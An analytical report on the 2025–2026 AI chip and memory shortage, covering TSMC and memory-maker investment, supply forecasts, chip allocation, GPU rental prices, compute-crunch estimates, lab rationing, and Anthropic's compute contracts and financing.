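Memory makers have repeatedly gone through booms and busts. High prices encourage all of them to build at once, and the new factories open together, often after demand has weakened. The resulting losses bankrupted one company after another. The industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three main ones. CNAS argues that the survivors hesitate to expand because overbuilding ruined their competitors.

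### Investment since 2022

CNAS finds that TSMC and the major memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though demand surged after ChatGPT's release. TSMC's own totals are consistent with this. The table's figures for 2021 to 2023 come from subtracting the years TSMC reported separately from its three-year and five-year totals.

| Year | TSMC's capital spending ($ billion) |
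|---|---|
| 2021–2022, yearly average | 33 |
| 2023 | 30.3 |
| 2024 | 29.8 |
| 2025 | 40.9 |
| 2026 (planned) | 60–64 |

CNAS concludes that this caution directly contributed to the present shortage, and the timing supports that conclusion. If TSMC had started more factories in 2023 and 2024, they would have been adding wafers in 2026 and 2027. But cutting back was reasonable, because TSMC had idle lines in 2023 and the memory makers were losing money. TSMC still had spare 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025, so the lower investment probably did little to limit the supply of AI chips before late that year.

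Investment has since risen quickly. In June 2026, Wei said TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July, the company raised its budget for the year by $8 billion. About 70 to 80 percent of the budget goes to advanced manufacturing processes and 10 to 20 percent to packaging, testing and related work. In October, Wei said TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese-language account of the third-quarter earnings call. Analysts' forecasts for TSMC's 2027 spending averaged $75 billion, with some as high as $90 billion.

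Capacity will probably grow more slowly than these budgets, because each new generation of factories costs more. TSMC says capacity for 2-nanometre wafers costs substantially more than the same amount of 3-nanometre capacity. SK Hynix is also raising its spending, but by less, from about 30 trillion won in 2025 to at least 40 trillion in 2026. It plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, mostly from one-off investment gains.

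### When supply might catch up

In January 2026, Wei hoped that the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029. Asked about 2027 on a call in April, he said that new fabs take time and that TSMC expected supply to remain very tight. CNAS took his remarks on that call to mean that the supply of advanced wafers could meet demand in 2027, but the transcript doesn't support so early a date. By July, Wei expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was unsure whether there would be a dip before then.

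SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to be worst in 2027 and to last through 2030, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026). Samsung also expects the shortage to last for years, partly because more complex manufacturing slows the opening of new capacity, as Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*.

The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell is more optimistic about supply. It expects the memory gap to narrow significantly in 2027 and sees a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang 2026, *Sigmaintell*). Some investors worry about oversupply even sooner. SK Hynix's new site at Yongin could add to DRAM supply from 2028 (Wang 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*).

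The memory makers know their own building schedules best, but they benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign long-term contracts. Their forecasts also depend on AI companies continuing to spend, because a fall in demand could end the shortage before the new factories open. By late October 2026, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending.

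### Expansion ahead of schedule

Supply could also catch up early if manufacturers expand faster than they announce, as TSMC has often done. In January 2026 it expected its revenue to grow by nearly 30 percent that year, and by October it expected about 44 percent. It brought forward its second Arizona fab, first to the second half of 2027 and then to the third quarter of that year. It also abandoned its usual practice of adding no more capacity to a process once the process reaches its capacity target. In April it announced a new 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2027. By October it had added another there for the first half of 2028.

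Both Tainan dates are less than two years after the announcements, but Wei says a fab takes two to three years to build, so TSMC had probably begun preparing the sites or buildings earlier. A list of announced factories can leave out capacity already on its way. Plans also change quickly. TSMC's estimate of the equipment it needed nearly doubled within two quarters, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s 20-Fab Buildout Fall Short as AI Chip Demand Doubles Equipment Orders* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report.

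Revenue growth overstates how much faster TSMC has expanded, because revenue also rises with prices. An analyst on the January call estimated that TSMC's average wafer price rose about 20 percent in 2025. That would account for more than half of that year's 36 percent revenue growth, though part of the price increase came from selling more of the newer, more expensive wafers.

The known schedule improvements are also small compared with the shortage. Moving the Arizona fab from the second half of 2027 to the third quarter gains a few months at most, while TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, put demand for advanced wafers at about three times supply in late 2025. Forecasts for packaging are the most likely to prove too low, since TSMC has expanded it fastest. There is little time left to start a new logic or memory factory that would add much output before 2028. If manufacturers keep finishing ahead of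 schedule, most of the extra chips will arrive in 2028 or later, and forecasters already disagree about whether that period will bring a shortage or a glut.

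## How scarce chips and computing time are shared out

Until new factories open, chipmakers cannot fill every order. Three rounds of decisions determine who gets a chip and how it is used. To make a TPU v7, Google first competes with Nvidia and other designers for manufacturing capacity at TSMC and the memory makers. Google then chooses whether the finished chip goes to its own laboratory, its cloud customers or another AI company such as Anthropic. If Anthropic gets the chip, it decides whether to use it for experiments or for serving customers.

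The first two rounds mostly change which company gets ahead. The third can change the pace of the whole field, because it sets how much compute goes into building better models.

### How suppliers choose among chip designers

TSMC reserves some capacity for customers with a long record of reliable demand, such as Apple, even if they pay less, according to CNAS. If it sold every wafer to the highest bidder, prices would rise until no customers were left waiting. Reserving capacity protects TSMC against idle factories, because Apple will probably still need phone chips in 2029 even if AI companies have cut their orders by then.

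*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC clearly favours AI customers over consumer electronics for its 3-nanometre wafers. AI chips sell for more because they are larger and need more complex packaging, and the AI laboratories' commitments run for several years. Apple can still have an advantage if it keeps a reserved amount and AI designers get most of the rest.

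How TSMC's wafers are split between phones and AI chips affects the total supply of compute. Chiam and colleagues expect phones to take 437,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. A quarter of those wafers would be enough for about 1.5 million more TPU v7s, or roughly 3.5 million H100-equivalents, if Google could also get the memory and packaging.

AI chip designers that place early and large orders have a strong advantage in securing manufacturing capacity. Duprey (2026) reported in *Here’s Why Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Holds the Keys to AI’s Explosive Growth* that Nvidia had secured more than half of TSMC's packaging capacity through 2027. Large commitments may also bring lower prices, since Epoch AI notes that wafer prices may vary with volume and contract terms. But even the largest customers can't get everything they ask for. CNAS cites a report that TSMC refused requests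 from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

Each company's share can change from year to year. In September 2026, Chen reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, but Amazon's chip unit had gained 3-nanometre wafers after expanding its designs. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging to fall in 2027 as AMD's rises (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

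Memory makers also choose how much HBM and how much ordinary DRAM to produce. HBM used to earn them much more, so they had a clear reason to make more of it. Chiam and colleagues found that by March 2026, the shortage had raised DRAM margins to about the same level or higher. A designer that wants more HBM will therefore probably have to offer more than the current contract price, and the next big round of negotiations covers 2027. Nvidia has secured the most HBM so far, and its share of the world's HBM rose from about 45 percent in early 2024 to more than 75 percent in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

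### The cut in forecasts of Google's output

Even a large company like Google can lose out in the first round. Duprey reported in January 2026 that Google had cut its 2026 production target from four million TPUs to three million because it couldn't get enough CoWoS packaging. CNAS claims only that analysts revised their forecasts. In December, AI Gossip (2025), an account on an investment app, had already relayed a media report that forecasts of four million were wrong because TSMC's packaging capacity would not grow substantially until 2027.

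Other forecasts imply a smaller shortfall. DIGITIMES expected Google to ship 3.3 million TPUs in 2026. According to Deep News, JPMorgan raised its forecast to 3.7 million in the same week as Duprey's report because it expected TSMC to expand packaging faster. The shortfall against four million is therefore somewhere between 8 and 25 percent, though Google may never have planned to make that many.

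The shortfall likely occurred because Google was behind other customers in TSMC's queue. According to Wccftech, analysts at Fubon Research argued that TSMC had already committed its supply chain to Apple and Nvidia, while Google was a relatively new customer at such volumes. Google has since reportedly chosen Intel to package more than three million TPUs for 2028.

A million TPU v7s have more computing power than all the chips Google DeepMind used at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate. Losing that much computing power is serious for Google and the companies that rent its chips. The field as a whole loses much less, because TSMC could use the same packaging capacity for other companies' AI chips.

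### How chips reach cloud companies and laboratories

A firm order can matter more to a chip supplier than a possible sale at a good price. CNAS reports that when uncertainty over export rules held up sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to the newer Rubin chips, for which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had placed confirmed orders. Buyers with plenty of money still face limits on quantity. Elon Musk said in February that xAI would "take as many chips as our suppliers will give us".

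Google also has to choose how to share out the chips it designs, because it competes with some of the laboratories that rent them. A TPU supplied to Anthropic earns revenue for Google but helps a rival of Google DeepMind. Chiam and colleagues attribute the growth in TPU production to demand from both Google and outside customers such as Anthropic.

Many laboratories rent chips from cloud companies. These include giants such as Amazon and Microsoft, and smaller firms known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* divides this market by length of contract:

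- **Under three months:** customers rent whatever capacity is left over. By March 2026, this capacity had sold out for every type of GPU.
- **Three months to about three years:** smaller laboratories and AI start-ups rent most of their chips this way.
- **Four to five years:** large laboratories reserve whole clusters, often of 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or more.

Cloud companies like long contracts because they can borrow against them to buy more chips. Before late 2025, they competed for customers and gave priority to filling their machines. By March 2026, they could choose their customers and ask for longer contracts and higher prices. Some smaller laboratories agreed to pay more than 20 percent in advance, which had been unusual even for contracts of four years or more. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

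Large laboratories also renewed their contracts for older chips, so those chips did not return to the market. A start-up or university that needs a few dozen GPUs for a month therefore feels the shortage first, while a laboratory with a five-year contract can keep using its chips at the agreed price.

### H100 rents as a measure of scarcity

By 2026, the H100 was old enough that it should have been cheap to rent. A newer chip that does the same work for less limits what anyone will pay for an old one, as long as customers can get the newer chip:

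highest H100 rent = rent of new chip ÷ (work done by new chip ÷ work done by H100).

Since a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, an H100 should rent for no more than $2 an hour when a B200 rents for $5. The B200's advantage can be much larger for running large models. SemiAnalysis estimates that Blackwell chips produce 30 times as much text per second on frontier work as the H100 generation did a year earlier, although better software may account for part of that.

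The price of computing has also fallen steadily. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys about 30 percent more performance each year. At that rate, computing that rents for $1.70 would rent for about $1.31 a year later.

During an earlier slump, the newsletter Latent Space's *$2 H100s* warned that a company buying H100s at the prices of the time would lose money over five years if the chips rented for less than $1.65 an hour. By October 2025, the rent on a one-year contract had fallen to $1.70, according to SemiAnalysis. It then rose almost 40 percent in five months, though most people in the market had expected it to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived.

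Several reports give chip rental prices for the rest of 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, uses prices from the trading platform Ornn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the prices of completed rentals with advertised prices in October, and its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers late November.

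| Date | H100 rent per hour | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Hourly cloud rental | 정 |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Hourly cloud rental | 정 |
| 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed neocloud rentals | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price | EconoTimes |
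| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied rental price | EconoTimes |

These figures are not all measured the same way. Advertised prices were almost 30 percent higher than prices for completed rentals in the same week of October, so the apparent fall from September to October may come from the change of measure. But every figure from 2026 is well above the October 2025 low. In late November, the newspaper Sing Tao Daily reported that H100 rents had risen nearly 60 percent in a year.

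A comparison with the B200 helps explain the rise. On 7 September, a B200 rented for $6.75 an hour, or $2.70 per H100-equivalent, while an H100 cost $3.28. Customers were paying about a fifth more for the same computing power on an older chip, which makes sense only if they could not get enough B200s or needed H100s for particular jobs. By 28 November, the B200's implied rent had reached $9.52, or about $3.81 per H100-equivalent, and the H100 was the cheaper choice again. The figures for the two dates are based on different data, but the later figures suggest that rising rents for new chips were supporting the price of old ones.

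Besides scarcity, tighter credit may also be a cause. Sing Tao Daily mentions it, and it could lead companies that cannot borrow to buy chips to rent them instead. The shortage may have begun to ease at the end of the year. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported on 30 November that a sudden surplus had appeared in the previous weeks. American export controls may explain some of it, since Nvidia had just told its partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

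The rent for a B200 without a long contract rose 28 percent between May and November 2026, while the rent on 24-month contracts rose only 14 percent, according to Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The smaller rise on longer contracts also fits an expectation that chips will be easier to get within two years.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a compute crunch

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares how many tokens customers want with how many the world's chips could produce. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them was growing about 3.4-fold.

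To estimate capacity, Epoch AI imagined that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40 percent of the world's AI compute, were running Kimi K2.6, a capable Chinese model that anyone can download. It then calculated how long a rack of 72 GB200s takes to answer a batch of requests. A chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. For B requests, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the time in milliseconds is roughly

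max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B).

The first term is the time spent calculating, and the second is the time spent moving data. The fixed part of the second term, about 869 milliseconds, is mostly the time needed to load the AI model's stored numbers once for each output token, however many requests share them. Adding requests therefore makes the rack more efficient until B reaches about 869, when calculation becomes the limit. Epoch AI then adjusted its model to match 111 real tests, which lowered its estimate to about 400,000 output tokens a second per rack.

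Across all the racks, this gives 20 billion output tokens a second when requests have 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion when they have 25,000 and 500 million when they have 128,000. Agents that work on large computer programs often need the longest inputs, so they use far more capacity per answer. The annual growth of 3.4 times comes from the growth of the world's computing power. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips move data, is growing faster, at 4.1 times a year.

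Demand is harder to measure. Epoch AI used two token counts, one from Google and one covering all providers, and both had grown about tenfold in a year. It also estimated that software engineers would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if everyone who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta.

If both growth rates continued, the time until demand overtook capacity would be

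ln(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4) years.

The table applies this formula to Epoch AI's figures, counting from the time of its estimates.

| Input per request | Capacity (output tokens per second) | Time until a demand of 200 million catches up | Time until a demand of 4 billion catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
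| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 months | Already past |

Epoch AI estimates that the shortage had either begun by early 2026 or was still four years away, depending on its assumptions. It calls these estimates highly uncertain because it does not know how large the models generating today's tokens are or how long the inputs have become, and because changing prices have affected how much people use AI.

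The two growth rates also measure different things. The 3.4-fold growth in capacity is calculated for an unchanged model, but companies keep finding ways to get equally good answers from smaller models. The tenfold growth is in tokens that companies actually served, so they must have found the capacity for it, from more efficient models, idle chips or chips moved from other work. If efficiency improved by a factor of 2.9 a year, capacity would keep up with tenfold growth. The estimate is better evidence of a shortage for large models and long tasks than for AI use in general, and Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models.

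### What it costs to keep chips for research

When customers would pay for more computing time than a laboratory can offer, the laboratory gives up income on every chip it uses for research. Keeping 100,000 H100s for research for a year meant giving up about $1.5 billion in rent at October 2025 prices, or about $2.6 billion at late November 2026 prices.

Serving customers may pay better than renting out chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first four months of 2026, according to CNAS. A rough calculation suggests that its revenue per H100-equivalent serving customers rose from about $2.10 an hour to $4.50, so the income given up for each hour of research about doubled. This assumes that Anthropic served customers with 40 percent of its compute, in line with its 2025 spending, and that its 1.2 million H100-equivalents grew at a rate of fourfold a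 year.

Growing demand may not lead a laboratory to do less research, because it also makes a better model worth more. If one month of experiments leads to a model that customers prefer, the laboratory can earn more from all its chips later. Companies therefore weigh revenue now against revenue from the next model, and a company that is short of cash has more reason to choose revenue now.

Most reports suggest that AI companies still give research a large share of their compute. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI compute, told Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that research and development recently took about 60 percent of these companies' compute. That matches Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in 2025 and is somewhat above its estimate for OpenAI. Teams within the companies still compete for compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the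 company's most intense internal conversations were about how to divide compute among teams whose productivity depended on it.

Customers send most of their requests when they are awake, while training runs continue day and night. A laboratory that can reassign chips quickly between the two uses could therefore run experiments on spare capacity at night without turning customers away. Choosing between customers and experiments would be hardest at busy times.

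### How laboratories ration their users

In March 2026, Anthropic began limiting use at busy times, on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. Subscribers used up their five-hour allowances faster during those hours, although their weekly limits stayed the same. Some heavy users reported reaching the five-hour limit in 20 minutes. Anthropic also stopped some outside tools, including the agent OpenClaw, from using its flat-rate subscriptions, and encouraged people to work at quieter times.

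Companies can also ration quality. Scientific American reported that Anthropic had lowered a default setting for how its coding tool, Claude Code, thinks. ChatGPT's automatic mode picks a model for each question, so easy questions don't have to use an expensive one. Heim said the companies preferred limits to higher prices because limits let everybody use the product.

Companies short of computing time can also drop whole products. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, in the spring of 2026, while the number of developers using its coding assistant, Codex, each week rose to four million. In November 2025, Altman had said that a severe shortage of compute was keeping OpenAI from offering some new features and models.

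These cases are good evidence that laboratories lacked the capacity to serve everyone on the terms they had advertised, but weaker evidence of a chip shortage. A company that charges a flat monthly fee has reason to set limits even when chips are plentiful, because someone who uses AI ten times as much costs the company about ten times as much but pays the same. The timing of Anthropic's limits is stronger evidence of a shortage. Anthropic tightened limits in the morning but left the weekly totals unchanged, which it would have had little reason to do if cost were the only problem.

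We cannot tell from rationing alone whether research slowed down. A laboratory may limit its customers' computing time to protect its experiments, in which case the shortage reduces its revenue but has little effect on its research. It may also have cut computing time for both customers and research. The closure of Sora could have freed chips for Codex, for research or for neither, since a company may drop a product simply because it earns too little. To distinguish these cases, we would need to know how many chip-hours each laboratory gave to research before and after it imposed the limits.

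## How AI companies respond to a shortage of chips

An AI company that is short of chips can try to get a larger share of the supply, pay for more production, or use its existing chips more efficiently. A larger share for one company leaves less for the others, so only the other two responses give the field more computing power. However, a contract that reserves next year's chips for one company may also lead a manufacturer to build a factory, which would increase the total supply.

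### Long contracts and stockpiles

Anthropic's purchases are unusually well documented because it published a prospectus for its public share sale in October 2026. Demand for its agents Claude Code and Cowork had surprised the company that year. It signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

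Totals for Anthropic's compute commitments vary with what they include. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives at least $542 billion, while *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) adds chip leases and gives as much as $750 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts seven contracts worth $630 billion and reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of that amount. The figures below for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from an amended prospectus described in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

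| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment ($ billion) | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | Anthropic pays even if it doesn't use the capacity | Sean |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | Same | Sean |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | Same | Sean |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | Deals run through 2029 | Forlini |
| Partners in Anthropic Direct | 125.2, excluding interest | Five-year leases | Forlini |

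Anthropic has a plan, called Anthropic Direct, to equip data centres that partners build and run for it. Before this plan, Anthropic rented nearly all its computing capacity, and its own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI added Google as a supplier in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026.

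In the short run, these contracts mostly determine who gets the chips. The SpaceX deals are the clearest example, since they initially covered chips that xAI had already installed. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

AI companies have less reason to hoard finished chips than to reserve future ones. If a dollar buys 30 percent more performance each year, a chip stored for a year loses about 23 percent of its value, and its owner also loses a year of use. Storing parts can be worthwhile, however. Nvidia built up a stock of unpackaged H100 wafers in 2023, which took little capacity from TSMC's other customers because TSMC had idle production lines at the time.

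### Why companies order early

Suppose two AI companies each want 100 chips next year, but the factories can make only 120. Each company can sign a binding order now or wait. If both order at the same time, they get 60 chips each. If only one orders early, it gets all 100 and the other gets 20. A binding order is risky because the company has to pay even if its customers leave. Suppose this risk is equivalent to losing 10 chips. The table shows how many chips each company gets after subtracting for this risk.

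| | B orders early | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A orders early** | A 50, B 50 | A 90, B 20 |
| **A waits** | A 20, B 90 | A 60, B 60 |

Company A does better by ordering early whatever B does. It ends up with 50 instead of 20 if B also orders early, and 90 instead of 60 if B waits. The same is true for B, so both order early and end up with 50 each, although they would have had 60 each if both had waited. The factories make 120 chips in every case.

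If there turned out to be enough chips for everyone, ordering early would only cost each company 10. In a shortage, it gains 30. With a probability q of a shortage, the expected gain is

30q − 10(1 − q),

which is positive when q is above 25 percent. A company therefore doesn't have to be sure of a shortage to order early. A start-up that wants ten chips but can't sign a binding order might have got a few if the two large companies had waited. Now it gets none.

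Companies may also order more chips than they need, as chip buyers did during the pandemic shortage, and rivalry makes this worse. Suppose a manufacturer has 120 chips and divides them in proportion to orders. If two companies order 100 each, they get 60 each. If one orders 200 instead, it gets 80 and its rival gets 40. The rival then has reason to order 200 as well, which brings both back to 60.

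CNAS reports that customers have already booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and that they reserved all of a planned Arizona factory before construction began.

Binding contracts make it expensive for customers to order more than they need, so they are a better guide to demand than orders a customer can cancel. Samsung said some of its recent long-term agreements were "binding", unlike earlier ones, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* (2026). But a binding contract does not make final demand any more certain. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of its customers can leave at short notice. In June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, Kahn reports, a small fraction of what it has promised its suppliers. If demand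 falls, binding contracts will shift some of the loss from its suppliers to Anthropic.

### Paying for suppliers' factories

In the spring of 2026, large technology companies offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Some also offered to buy it lithography machines, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. One proposal concerned the first phase of the factory SK Hynix is building at Yongin. The Korea Times attributes this account to people familiar with the talks and doesn't name the companies.

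SK Hynix was cautious about buyers' offers of money because it already had plenty of cash, and accepting could have tied it to particular buyers and required it to charge them less. The money also could not have produced more memory quickly. One person involved described available capacity as "essentially zero". In August, SK Hynix approved more than $38 billion for two new memory factories, according to SiliconANGLE's *SK hynix approves $38B+ investment in two new memory fabs* (2026).

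Customers' money adds to the supply of chips only if it pays for a factory that the manufacturer would not otherwise have built. For a company as profitable as SK Hynix, protection against a fall in demand probably matters more than the cash. Memory makers and their customers have discussed two ways to provide that protection, a price band that sets the highest and lowest price for each year and a prepayment of 30 to 40 percent.

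The earlier example of a $10 billion factory shows how a prepayment could change the decision to build. When full, the factory sells $7.5 billion of wafers a year. Suppose customers prepay 35 percent of each year's purchases and lose the money if they cancel. The owner then keeps about $2.6 billion for a year in which the factory stands idle. In the more cautious version of the example, where an idle factory costs $4 billion a year in write-offs and lower prices, the loss falls to $1.4 billion. The expected yearly gain from building becomes

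2.25p − 1.4(1 − p),

where p is the probability that demand fills the factory. This is positive when p is above 38 percent, compared with 64 percent without the prepayment. The manufacturer would now build the third factory in the earlier table, which had a 50 percent chance of filling up. A prepayment may move chips from one customer to another this year and still increase the total a few years later.

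Memory makers may also give financial support to the AI companies that buy their chips. *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* (Hsiao, November 2026) describes industry talk of Samsung and SK Hynix doing this. It would protect their future orders, but they would lose money if their customers' investments failed.

Broadcom has already taken on such a risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how it helped Anthropic obtain more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs:

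1. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for the deal.
2. That company buys the TPUs as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the TPUs. It then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

The largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75 percent interest, while the unsupported part pays 8.5 percent, partly because the unsupported lenders are also repaid last. In October, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reported that Broadcom would also lend money itself. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that this loan created potential conflicts of interest.

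These loans pay for chips rather than chip factories, so they first improve Anthropic's place in the queue for chips. Similar loans worth about $15.2 billion, partly backed by Google, are paying for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic. These data centres add usable compute if chips would otherwise have had nowhere to run.

### Other manufacturers and new factories

Chip designers can also look for capacity outside TSMC, as Google reportedly did when it chose Intel to package more than three million TPUs for 2028. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report, reports that overflow packaging orders are going to Amkor and UMC, and that Intel is offering its own packaging method to Google and Amazon. TSMC plans to double its packaging capacity to 260,000 wafers a month between the end of 2026 and 2028.

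More packaging increases the number of chips only when packaging is the input in shortest supply. In the earlier example where memory set the limit, a second packaging supplier would not have added any chips. It could still have helped Google package more TPUs, using memory and wafers that would otherwise have gone into Nvidia's chips. Intel's work for Google will therefore add the most to world supply if memory and wafers become easier to get by 2028.

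Elon Musk has proposed building a chip factory through his car company, Tesla. According to reports CNAS cites, he described the choice in January 2026 as "Hit the chip wall or make a fab", and said in March that the project would launch within a week. Even at TSMC's pace, a factory begun in March 2026 would not reach high output until sometime between 2029 and 2031. A company without TSMC's experience would probably take longer, and it would also have to develop or license a manufacturing process.

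### Purpose-built chips

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are designed for AI work, unlike Nvidia's GPUs, which have a wider range of uses. Buying them makes AI companies less dependent on Nvidia and its prices. Anthropic, for instance, has agreed to take about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs between 2027 and 2031, according to the investment site inter.capital.

Google's and Amazon's chips depend on the same suppliers as Nvidia's and AMD's: TSMC for logic wafers and packaging, and the same three memory makers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI found that memory-heavy chips, including Nvidia's B300 and Google's TPU v7, drove up the four designers' demand for HBM in late 2025. If Google gets the memory for another 100,000 TPUs, Nvidia can't use that memory in its own chips.

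A purpose-built chip increases total compute only if it does more useful work with the parts in shortest supply. Suppose the world has enough memory for 100,000 Nvidia chips, and a new chip does the same work with 20 percent less memory. If half the memory goes into the new chip, factories can make 50,000 Nvidia chips and 62,500 new ones, which raises total compute by 12.5 percent. A chip that is cheaper only because its designer charges less than Nvidia would leave the total unchanged.

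Recent chips have not saved memory in this way. The B200 has about 77 gigabytes of memory per H100-equivalent and the B300 has about 115, compared with 80 on the H100. However, the B300's extra memory is useful for running large models.

Anthropic spreads its purchases across several chip designers. It trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which it says lets it match each job to the most suitable chip and makes its service more resilient. In July 2026, it agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). Using several designers protects Anthropic if one designer's chips are late or sell out, but offers much less protection against a problem at TSMC, which all four designers depend on.

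### Getting more work out of existing chips

By May 2026, Meta had said it would keep some older data centres running longer than planned because new servers could not "keep pace with demand growth in the near term". CNAS links the decision to the shortage of DRAM. Keeping old servers in service requires no new memory, which leaves more for other buyers.

Using chips for longer adds little compute while the stock grows quickly. If yearly additions keep growing 2.5-fold, as in the earlier projection, all the chips sold before 2025 would make up about 2 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2028, even if every one were still running. If additions stopped growing, those chips would make up 11 percent. Keeping old chips is therefore most valuable in a long shortage, provided there is enough electricity. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so a company short of electricity may have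 to switch off old chips to run new ones.

Better scheduling also helps. According to Forlini, Anthropic's prospectus describes software, built over years, that assigns jobs to chips across several cloud companies. The company's revenue for each dollar spent on compute rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Scheduling may have contributed, but so may prices, usage limits or more customers using capacity Anthropic had already rented.

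Serving smaller models can save much more compute. For example, if ChatGPT's automatic mode sends half of all requests to a model that needs a quarter as much compute, the same chips can answer 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 1.6 times as many requests. This works only if the smaller model's answers are good enough for users, which depends partly on algorithmic progress that makes small models more capable.

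### Who can afford to wait

Scarcity favours companies that can promise large payments years ahead, even if they are young or unprofitable. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, and the plan has since attracted nearly $50 billion in debt, according to Epoch AI. But much of the financing depended on Google and Broadcom, which profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs. A start-up without such a backer would have to pay more to borrow, and might not be able to borrow at all.

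Large AI laboratories are vulnerable to shortages too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's compute, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Companies that own their chips are safer from this than companies that rent them. Memory makers have reasons not to sell all their memory to the biggest buyer. One person told The Korea Times that suppliers feared attention from regulators and didn't want to back the wrong company in the AI race.

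The evidence on start-ups consists mostly of the rental terms described earlier. At March 2026 prices, a start-up that rents 1,000 H100s for three years owes about $62 million, so a 20 percent deposit means paying more than $12 million before training anything. Such terms made it harder to start an AI company that trains its own models, but they don't show how many founders gave up. If the shortage ends, start-ups could gain an advantage by renting at lower prices while larger rivals are still paying for contracts they signed in 2026.

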